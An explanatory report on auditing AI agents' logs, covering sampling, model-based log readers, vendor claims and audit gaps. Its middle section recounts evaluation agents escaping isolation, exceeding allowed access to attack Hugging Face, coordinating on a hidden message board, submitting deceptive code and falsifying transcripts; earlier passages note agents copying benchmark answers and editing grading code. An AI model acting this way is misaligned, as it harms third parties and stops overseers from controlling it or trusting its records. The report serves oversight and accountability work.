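A log is useful as evidence only once somebody has examined it. The law firm's document agent might make 10,000 tool calls in a month, far more than an auditor can read closely. The auditor can read a random sample, have a program check every entry against a rule, or have a language model read the log. Each method misses different things, so large investigations tend to combine them.

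### Rule checks and model readers

A rule check is a program that applies a fixed test to every log entry, such as whether the recipient's domain is on the approved list. It takes little compute and gives the same result each time. It works well on structured fields such as recipients and hashes, but badly on free text, because the auditor has to guess in advance how a problem will be worded.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators, describes a model that did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Some of the low-scoring logs showed the agent declining key steps as too dangerous, so the researchers searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models word refusals in many different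 ways. The number of hits therefore did not show how common refusals were.

A model reader is a language model that receives part of a log along with a question, such as whether the agent refused to do something. It can recognise a refusal in any wording and read far more than a person can. It also makes mistakes, as models did when judging altered logs in Dai and colleagues' study. According to Dubois and colleagues, model readers look promising for detecting explicit signs of cheating, but their performance varies with context, and they work best when people check the results.

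An operator should therefore test a model reader on logs that have known right answers and were not used to write the reader's instructions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) does this by dividing its material into a development set and a test set. NIST likewise describes designing and validating such a tool as a loop.

Even an accurate reader produces many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 100 of the million actions in a log break a rule. A reader that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions would flag 90 violations and about 10,000 harmless actions. A person would have to check more than a hundred flagged actions for each real violation.

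### How large a sample has to be

If a share *p* of all actions breaks a rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* actions contains at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 action in 10,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 percent, chance of containing a violation. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs to sample about 30,000 actions.

| Actions sampled | 1 in 100 breaks the rule | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
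|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A sample without violations also does not prove that the agent committed none. If 1 percent of actions broke the rule, a sample of 300 would contain no violations about 5 percent of the time. An auditor who finds nothing in 300 actions can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 percent. For an agent that makes 10,000 calls a month, that could still mean up to about 100 violations a month.

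The formula assumes that the log is much larger than the sample. If the firm's March log has 10,000 entries and only one records a violation, a sample of 300 again has a 3 percent chance of including it. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to read 9,500 entries.

What an auditor finds also depends on whether they sample single actions or whole runs. Suppose the agent's 10,000 actions come from 200 runs of 50 actions each, and one run contains forty forbidden emails. A sample of 300 single actions has about a 70 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of six whole runs also covers 300 actions but has only a 3 percent chance of including the bad run. But an auditor who reads a whole run can catch violations that are only recognisable in context, such as an agent rewording an email after a refusal.

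These figures hold only if the reader recognises every violation in the sample. A reader who misses half of them needs to review about 60,000 actions instead of 30,000.

The firm can often avoid the problem by narrowing the search. If the rule concerns external email and the agent sent 200 such emails in March, a rule check can pick out those entries and the auditor can read all of them. Dubois and colleagues also recommend oversampling rare but important cases and reviewing successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may indicate a shortcut. A targeted sample like this is more likely to turn up violations, but the auditor can't use it directly to estimate how common violations are.

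### What logs revealed behind agents' test scores

Much of the published work on reading agent logs concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare agents. A benchmark usually reports only whether the agent succeeded at each task, so the logs can help reviewers check the score.

*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes an automated review of 2,184 of the 25,000 runs collected by a public leaderboard. One agent found the benchmark's dataset in a web search and took the answer from its page. Another, asked to reproduce a scientific paper's results, failed to process a file and submitted a fixed value instead.

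In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports by several safety organisations. They found that scores can be too high because agents look up answers or change the grading code. Scores can also be too low. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and a faulty grading rule led one benchmark to underestimate a model by 17 percent.

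Kirgis and colleagues' case study uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. One of the benchmark's measures counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. After reading the logs, they concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate the performance of leading agents by nearly 50 percent. They also found failures that the score did not reflect and that were likely to be catastrophic in real use.

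A company that wants to deploy an agent has most reason to worry about harmful steps that a good score can hide. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of this, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount and web agents that broke written policies on when to ask the user for input. These examples are good evidence that a completion rate cannot support a claim about compliance, but they do not show how many agents break their rules, because the researchers did not measure how often such failures happen.

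They also argue that the purpose of a review should determine which errors matter most. An operator looking for an agent that deleted a database needs only a few confirmed cases, and people can easily check each hit, so the search should miss as little as possible, even if it produces more false alarms. This is sensible when there are only dozens of hits, but it would not work for the reader above, which returned 10,000 false alarms.

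### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of them found one another through an internal server that supplied software packages, and used it as a message board. Some reached the internet, and agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass the test.

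These were not customer deployments. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and it ran the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the public version has. The case is therefore poor evidence of how deployed agents behave. It is still valuable because outsiders were allowed to examine an operator's records of a serious incident and then described what they could and could not establish.

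Those outsiders were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

### Who selected the transcripts

OpenAI selected the transcripts, each of which records one agent's run, including its reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR drew 100 random messages from a copy of the message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR looked for the agent that had written each one. It found the agent for only three of them. OpenAI later found six, and after a larger check it estimated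 that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR knew the selection rule, which was simply to include every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. METR repeated its test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one untraced message in 100 is compatible with almost 5 percent of the activity being missing from the transcripts.

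METR compared the records in one direction, from the message board to the transcripts. This exposed gaps in the first set of 285 transcripts that nobody could have found by reading them more carefully. The comparison would have been less effective against deliberate deception, because both records came from OpenAI's systems. It also could not reveal agents that never wrote on this board. METR found some communication through other channels but believes it was only a small share of the total.

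### How three people reviewed 1,300 transcripts

The two sets came to about 1,300 different transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators could not read them all in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the review. METR describes twelve sweeps of the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour. In each sweep, the model listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote conclusions. The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with parts of transcripts, usually ones the model had picked out. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

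Some of the best-known findings therefore depend on a model's reading of the logs. METR's figure of roughly 700 agents taking part in the attack comes from one of these sweeps. Another sweep looked for agents that had considered warning a human. Only three to six of its ten hits were real, and none of those led to a warning. People can check ten hits by hand, but they have no comparable way to find cases the model missed.

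The investigators caught some of the model's errors. One analysis left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from three of the sweeps.

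GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but says it might have missed them. If OpenAI had agreed to share the transcripts with another company, repeating a few sweeps with that company's model would have reduced this risk.

The task was still large enough to justify using a model. METR says the investigation would not have been feasible in the available time without one. However, it also says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

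### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing power. METR estimated them by finding places where a tool's output happened to show the current time and spacing the actions between those places evenly. To check the method, it hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

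This was accurate enough to put the main stages of a five-day incident in order, but many questions about permission would need more precise times. In Zhao's example, the approval came three seconds before the agent's log entry for the email, so with a median error of 12 seconds, a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had waited for approval.

Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity. When an agent's container reset, the record of its recent actions disappeared. Some transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. METR estimates that its transcripts contain a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

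Agents could have changed or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to the server. METR considers this unlikely because it saw no successful attempt and little reason for one, but it had no transcripts from after 13 July. If a checkpoint of the board's contents had been stored elsewhere on 13 July, reviewers could have detected later changes to messages posted before then.

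METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the difference.

### What METR took on OpenAI's word

The investigators could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing too. The conclusions in METR's report therefore depend on OpenAI to different degrees.

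| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The final transcripts cover most activity on the message board | METR's test with 100 random messages |
| Nobody had redacted the transcripts that METR received | OpenAI's assurance; METR noticed no sign of redaction |
| METR missed no critical step between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's assurance; METR saw one transcript from before 6 July |
| The main board held at least 95 percent of the messages that agents exchanged through the package server | OpenAI's estimate, which METR found plausible but did not check carefully |
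| OpenAI never intended the main model for production | OpenAI's statement |
| The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Hugging Face's account and METR's reading of the transcripts |

The largest gap in the record is the early period. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package server, which removed an earlier message board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so some record of that board may still exist. An outside party would need that record to judge whether the events of July were foreseeable.

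### Alerts that did not stop the runs

METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the alerts comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI reported that staff or monitoring tools noticed the agents' behaviour several times before the company stopped the evaluation for good, which is unflattering enough to be credible.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
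|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the server down and blocked the routes they had identified; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
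| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

By 8 July, a day after the restart, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. OpenAI's account includes no alert during the attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July.

More logging would probably not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders already knew that the scanning came from an evaluation and that the agents were leaving messages for one another. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the existence of the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Unlike an enforcement point, an alert has no effect until a person acts on it. So when a vendor says that it monitors its agents around the clock, a reader still doesn't know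 who receives the alerts or whether that person may stop a run.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. By its own retrospective estimate, its current monitoring, in which models examine agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person receiving it had decided differently from the staff on call in June.

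### Two companies' logs, and the delay before disclosure

Hugging Face discovered the attack independently. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. While following up the previous day's alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI disclosed the connection the next day.

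This was reconciliation between the operator of the agents and the target of their actions. Each company held a record that the other did not control, and the shared credentials, server name and account served as the correlation identifiers. The match established who was responsible far more convincingly than either company's logs could have alone. The case also shows that a detailed log helps little if nobody reads it. OpenAI's transcripts had recorded the agents' actions and reasoning since the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI made the connection only nine days later, prompted by an alert about something else.

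Nine days is short compared with some cases. An agent reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but notification came only in September. By then, logs kept for 90 days may no longer cover the incident.

### The terms of the investigation

A critic could reasonably object to the terms of METR's work. A financial auditor whose client set such terms would have to disclose a serious limitation of scope. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with METR on seven questions, which left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It also commented on drafts and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

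METR discloses most of this itself. It accepted the free computing but no payment. It states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The investigators also acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their substantive conclusions and praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data than it had first planned.

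The way METR obtained the transcripts supports its account to some extent. METR said in its first reports that the evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI responded by inviting the investigators back and giving them far more transcripts. An operator intent on hiding the agents' behaviour would probably not have done so. But this cooperation was voluntary and concerned what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The public has only OpenAI's explanation of why staff let the evaluation continue in June.

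## How to restate a vendor's claim so that records can decide it

METR's investigators worked from seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. Advertising doesn't come with such questions, so anyone checking a claim like "a person approves every external email" first has to work out what it commits the vendor to. It is unclear, for example, whether a click in a chat window counts as approval, or whether the claim covers emails sent last year. Two people with the same complete logs could interpret the claim differently and reach opposite verdicts.

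### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which determines the verdict for any given state of the records.

The parties have to settle all four before anyone reaches a verdict, and preferably before anyone reads the records. Otherwise, a firm that finds an unapproved email to a newspaper could decide that a click in the chat window counted as approval, and a critic could decide that a lawyer's approval of forty documents at once did not count.

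The definition does not specify who must be able to obtain the records, so a claim might be auditable for the firm's own auditor while an injured client has no access to the evidence. Zhao advises buyers to ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can get the records. Writing the answer into the claim would be sensible.

For a claim that every action within the scope meets a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

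- *Contradicted*: the required records establish that an authenticated action within the scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action within the scope, and each of those actions complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither condition holds. The auditor then also names the missing record.

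For an email, authenticating the action means showing that the message went out and that the agent sent it. Nian and colleagues apply a similar test to one action at a time, so they do not need evidence that the records captured every action. An auditable claim can still be undecidable, for instance if someone loses a required record.

### What the method takes from auditing, and what it leaves out

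Zhao adapted the definition from the checks a practitioner makes before accepting an assurance engagement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires the criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers of the final report. In Zhao's version, the policy replaces the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. He adds the names of those who wrote the records because an agent's operator often writes the evidence about itself.

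The auditing standard also supports fixing the terms early. A practitioner may not agree to change them without reasonable justification. If the terms do change, the practitioner may not disregard evidence already obtained.

Zhao's four elements do not include a test of whether the policy is any good. A vendor could write a policy that permits every email, and the records would easily support its claim that the agent complied. A reader therefore has to judge the policy separately.

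The method also leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, which affects how to read its verdicts. Without a materiality threshold, one unapproved email among 10,000 contradicts the claim. That is the right result for a client whose file was emailed to a newspaper, but a customer comparing two vendors would learn more from the rate of violations.

Without sampling, the auditor must account for every email to support the claim. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can instead accept a low risk of error and give "reasonable assurance". For "limited assurance", the practitioner reports only whether anything came up that suggested a material misstatement. The IAASB requires a limited assurance report to state that its level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, so a customer whose vendor cites an assurance report should check which kind it is.

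A practitioner must also decline the work if they have reason to believe the independence requirements will not be met. Anyone, including the vendor, can fill in Zhao's worksheet, and he does not present its verdicts as assurance opinions.

### Rewriting "a person approves every external email"

In Zhao's teaching case, the restated claim is roughly that every email the agent sent with an attachment to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

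Version 3 requires each of these emails to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. Grants that the agent obtained on its own behalf do not count, because an agent can get a valid access token without any user's involvement, as Kasselman and colleagues describe.

The claim relies on three records. The agent writes its own log, which the operator supplies. The authorization server writes the grant log, which the identity team exports. The mail gateway writes the delivery log, which the IT department exports. All external email must pass through the gateway, so its log can show whether any external emails are missing from the agent's log.

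The restated claim is narrower than the original. It would still be true if the agent pasted a client's entire summary into the body of an email and sent it without approval, or if one approval covered a batch of documents. Zhao's worksheet keeps the original wording next to the new version, and readers should compare the two before treating a verdict on the restated claim as a verdict on the original.

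### The same claim in five states of evidence

Zhao considers the March claim in five situations, which he labels A to E. The table gives the verdict in each and the record that could change it.

| Evidence | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent's configuration only | March claim undecidable | The delivery and grant logs for March |
| B. Three matching records for email tx-19 | tx-19 complied; March claim still undecidable | A matching grant for every other delivery, which would support the claim |
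| C. A confirmation without a grant for tx-23 | tx-23 violated P-7; March claim contradicted | A grant that covers tx-23, or proof of a gap in the grant log |
| D. A lost grant log for the hour of tx-31 | tx-31 undecidable | A backup of the lost log |
| E. A verified agent log that lacks one email | That email undecidable | A gateway record of which program sent it |

In state A, the auditor has the list of tools the agent may call and a setting for an approval step. The auditor can use these to settle a claim about the configuration, but not one about what the agent sent in March, because neither contains any emails. If the firm had said that its agent could email only the outside counsel, the list would contradict that claim, because it places no limit on the recipient's domain.

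In state B, the finding does not depend on what the agent reported. The gateway itself computed the attachment's hash, which matches the hash in the grant. The grant's token is genuine and was valid when the agent sent the email. But this evidence covers only one email, and the auditor must match all the others to grants before the records support the March claim.

In state C, one email is enough to decide the claim, even if every other record for March is missing. The gateway logged the delivery of that email, tx-23, to a press address, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. The grant log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant for this email, and it contains none.

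The verdict follows from the policy the firm chose, though it may seem harsh if the lawyer did click "confirm" in the chat window and wanted the email to go out. Under a policy that accepted such clicks, tx-23 would not contradict the claim. The records could not support the claim either, because the only evidence of the click would come from the agent's own interface.

For tx-31 in state D, the agent's log records no grant or correlation identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A lawyer may have approved the email, so the auditor should not report a violation of P-7. The auditor should report the lost log separately as a failure of record-keeping.

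In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, but it lists only three emails, while the gateway recorded four. No outside party holds a checkpoint, so the firm could have rewritten the log. Alternatively, the agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the harness may have failed to log it, or a person may have used the agent's account.

The auditing standard ISA 315 covers the last possibility under "occurrence", which ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains as meaning that a recorded event happened and pertains to the organisation under audit. The gateway shows that the email went out but not whether the agent sent it. If the agent did, the email contradicts the March claim, because the grant log contains no matching grant. If a person sent it, the claim does not cover it.

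Zhao made up these records for teaching, without running an agent, and nobody has tested the method. He suggests testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and re-signing a shortened log. The test would count correct verdicts and false findings of a violation, and measure how long each check takes. It would also be useful to check whether two auditors who start from the same advertisement write the same restated claim. If they often disagree, auditors using the method would argue about the wording instead of the evidence, though they would at least do so before anyone has seen the results.

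### Six common claims

Zhao applies the same approach to six statements that operators often make.

| Statement | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records that identify the model, its tool descriptions and each versioned control, all matching those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
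| "Every external action is logged." | Entries with the arguments that determine each action's effect, reconciled in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant that covers each transmission and its arguments and was valid at the time | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
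| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, checked against the records for the two previous claims | Rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hashes checked against a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record that the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
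| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The version tested, results for each data source next to a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds for a new deployment or data source |

The statement about complete and tamper-proof logs combines two claims, and no record can show that logs are tamper-proof. A careful vendor would call them "tamper-evident" and claim completeness separately.

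The last statement concerns test results instead of the agent's actions, so it needs a different rule. The "trivial baseline" is a method that takes no skill, such as flagging every configuration in Zhao's CatchBench as excessive. Results for each data source also matter because, in that benchmark, the rules based on OWASP guidance scored from 0.411 to 0.961 on individual sources. On one source, a rule that used only the order of items in a configuration got a perfect score, so a high score there reflects how the data was assembled more than a tool's ability to find excess rights.

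### A real sentence from a vendor

Mistral, a French AI company, offers an agent called Work that can act in a user's email and other tools. Mistral's product documentation page *Safety and approvals* states, "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it."

The sentence contains part of a policy, the requirement for the user's approval, but "important" is open to interpretation. The page then gives a more precise rule, under which Work stops and asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. That list omits reading, although a law firm might consider it important if an agent opened the wrong client's folder. The sentence also does not specify a version of the rule, or whether approval of an email covers its exact recipient and attachment.

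Its scope is incomplete too. "In a connected tool" limits which actions it covers, but the sentence gives no time period, so it is unclear whether a failure last spring would count. It also doesn't specify which records would test the claim, who or what writes them, or what result would decide it. None of this suggests that the statement is false. Mistral wrote it to explain a product to users, and most companies' documentation would probably be no more specific.

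A law firm that uses Work could, for example, restate the sentence as a claim that in March a signed-in user approved the recipient, text and attachment of every email that Work sent from the firm's Gmail accounts. The emails would appear in Google's records, which Mistral does not write. But if only Mistral recorded the approvals, those records could not support the claim under Zhao's conditions, because the company being examined would have written the only evidence of approval. An email without an approval could still contradict the claim, provided that the approval log was complete and the firm could show that Work had sent the email.

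Google describes a similar feature more cautiously. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending communications, and its safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists placing an order without the user's confirmation among the risks. Google's wording is more candid than Mistral's but harder to test. One unapproved email would contradict Mistral's "nothing important happens without you signing off", but even many would be consistent with "aims to ask". Customers who want a checkable commitment from Google would have to negotiate one.

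### Who should bear the doubt when a record is missing

When the verdict is "undecidable", a client still has to decide whether to stay with the firm, and a regulator whether to act. Zhao asks who should bear this uncertainty and whether a missing record should ever count as a violation, but leaves both questions open for discussion.

There is a good case for counting doubt against the operator, because it decides what to log, how long to keep it and whether anyone else keeps a second record, while an injured client decides none of this. The operator also has the wrong incentive if missing records don't count against it. Suppose the law firm had lost the grant log for the day of tx-23. The verdict would change from contradicted to undecidable, which would leave the firm better off. The firm would also have little reason to pay for a second writer whose records could only expose its violations.

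But a rule that treats every missing record as a violation would produce false findings. A lawyer may have approved tx-31 even though the storage failure lost the record of it. The lost log may also have belonged to a supplier that the firm does not control. The rule would also give operators a reason to record everything and keep it indefinitely, which would reduce the privacy of the people in the logs. An accuser could wait until a retention period ended and then win because the records were gone.

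If assurance practitioners cannot obtain enough evidence, the IAASB requires them to qualify their conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. A qualified conclusion might state that the March emails complied "except for" the possible effects of the lost hour. The company would not get a clean report, but the practitioner would not be accusing it of a violation without evidence.

The reason for the gap also matters. Practitioners must ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If it refuses, they must reconsider its integrity and how far they can rely on its other evidence. They also cannot accept an engagement if the client's restrictions would probably prevent them from reaching a conclusion, unless the law requires them to accept it.

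A similar division of the burden of proof would work for claims about agents. A vendor that says "every" should have to support that claim, and should narrow or withdraw it if the records cannot support it. Someone who accuses the firm of a particular violation should need evidence of it. Under this rule, after the log was lost in state D, the firm could no longer say that a person had approved every email in March, and a client could not say that nobody had approved tx-31.

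This is still hard on a client who was harmed by tx-31 but cannot prove it because the firm lost its log. A contract that covers missing records would protect her better. Nian and colleagues propose a six-question disclosure form for agent systems, the Auditability Card, whose last question is what happens when logs are missing or detached. In their sample answer, the Aegis firewall has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence. A client who received that answer before signing could ask for a backup held elsewhere.

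She could also ask the firm to make record-keeping part of the policy. Version 4 of P-7 might require the firm to produce the grant for any email on request for two years. If the firm then lost the log for tx-31, it would have violated version 4 whether or not a lawyer had approved the email.

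## What an outside party can check without an independent audit

Suppose the law firm rents the document agent as an online service instead of running it itself. The vendor keeps the agent's log and controls its settings, and no independent auditor has examined either. The firm's best evidence comes from records the vendor did not write, followed by tests the firm designs. Certificates and documents the vendor supplies are weaker evidence, because the vendor decides what they cover.

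### Records the customer already holds

A hosted agent has to connect to the customer's systems, which can keep their own logs. The customer's mail gateway logs each message from the agent's account. Its identity provider, which handles sign-ins for staff and software, logs when the agent's account signed in and which permissions an administrator gave it. File storage and databases can log what the account opened or changed, although many databases do not log reads unless an administrator turns this on. If the vendor cannot edit these logs, the customer can use any of them as the second record in a reconciliation.

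Invoices can also help check the log, because the vendor writes them for a different purpose and the customer keeps a copy. Suppose the March invoice charges for 4,120 agent tasks, but the exported log contains 3,980. The vendor should be able to explain the other 140. For example, it may have billed retries as separate tasks or closed the billing month in a different time zone. An invoice is only a rough check on the total, and it cannot show details such as where an email went.

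Infosecurity Magazine suggests an exercise that takes little effort. A company picks one consequential action an agent took last week and tries to explain it using only existing records. The company should be able to show which agent acted, what the agent was allowed to do, why the action was permitted, what information influenced it and how events unfolded. If the company does this before a dispute, it still has time to start keeping any records it lacks.

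### Two hundred test actions

In a test, the customer knows how many actions the agent took, a number that the vendor's log cannot supply.

The firm could create a folder of invented documents and a mailbox that it controls, then ask the agent to perform five kinds of harmless action, 40 times each: sending an email, reading a file, changing a file, querying a database and adding a calendar entry. Each action has its own marker, such as a unique file name, so that it can match only one log entry. The firm counts an action only if its own systems confirm it, because the model might skip a request. After allowing for any delay in the vendor's logging, the firm exports the log and compares it with the list of confirmed actions. It might find entries for 197 of the 200 actions.

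If the vendor claims that it logs every action, those three missing entries contradict the claim for the test period without any need for statistics, provided the claim covers the log that the firm received. The vendor may have a more complete internal log and lose entries when it exports them. In that case, it could be logging every action even though customers can't see them all.

The test also gives a rough estimate of how often entries go missing. The observed rate is 1.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 4.3 percent. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month, that interval corresponds to about 30 to 430 missing entries a month. The estimate assumes that the test actions resemble the agent's ordinary work and that entries go missing independently.

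The second assumption fails if one fault caused all three omissions. Suppose all three missing actions were file reads. If entries went missing at random, the chance that all three would be the same kind of action is about 4 percent (39/199 × 38/198). The vendor's software probably has a problem with logging file reads, and the omission rate for file reads is 3 in 40, or 7.5 percent. The firm should test more file reads before it relies on the overall rate.

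If the log had contained all 200 actions, the firm could have said with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 percent of such actions go missing. That estimate would not cover kinds of action the firm didn't try, or accounts the vendor treats differently.

The firm can also test whether the policy blocks a forbidden action by having the agent email the firm's own mailbox at an unlisted domain. A customer of a hosted service usually cannot insert a tool call into the harness, so it has to ask the model to send the email. If the email arrives, the policy did not block the call. If it does not arrive, the model may never have attempted the call, and only the vendor's log can show whether the policy blocked one.

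Before running either test, the firm should check its contract, since many online services restrict security testing. It should also use only its own accounts and invented data.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

Outsiders have found real gaps with much smaller tests. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he found the gap by accident, while trying to generate log entries to test one of the company's own features. He then found that a user could cause the omission on purpose, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read files through Copilot without leaving the usual trace.

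Korman reported the problem on 4 July, and Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. According to Korman, Microsoft first said this was because customers did not need to act, and later said it was because the flaw was not rated "critical". On 14 August, it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman concedes that the second reason matches Microsoft's policy, but he disagrees with the decision.

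His objection is strong. An automatic update corrects future log entries, but customers cannot learn from it that last month's log may be incomplete. A company that used that log in an investigation or a lawsuit would want to know. The gap may also have existed for a long time, since heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described it at a security conference in August 2024. Korman's tests do not show how many entries are missing from customers' logs.

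*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports a single test, run after the fix by someone other than Microsoft or Korman. The test repeated the kind of request that had caused the problem, and the audit record listed the files. Microsoft also stores details of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes and offers them through a separate programming interface. A customer can compare these sources, but Microsoft's software produces all of them, so one fault could affect more than one.

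A second case involved Copilot Studio, with which companies build their own agents. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions that its audit log should contain. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, describes how the monitoring company Datadog created an agent in its own account, carried out several of the listed actions and waited 24 hours before searching the log. Four kinds of action had left no entry:

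- changing how users have to sign in to the agent
- changing the settings for logging the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version.

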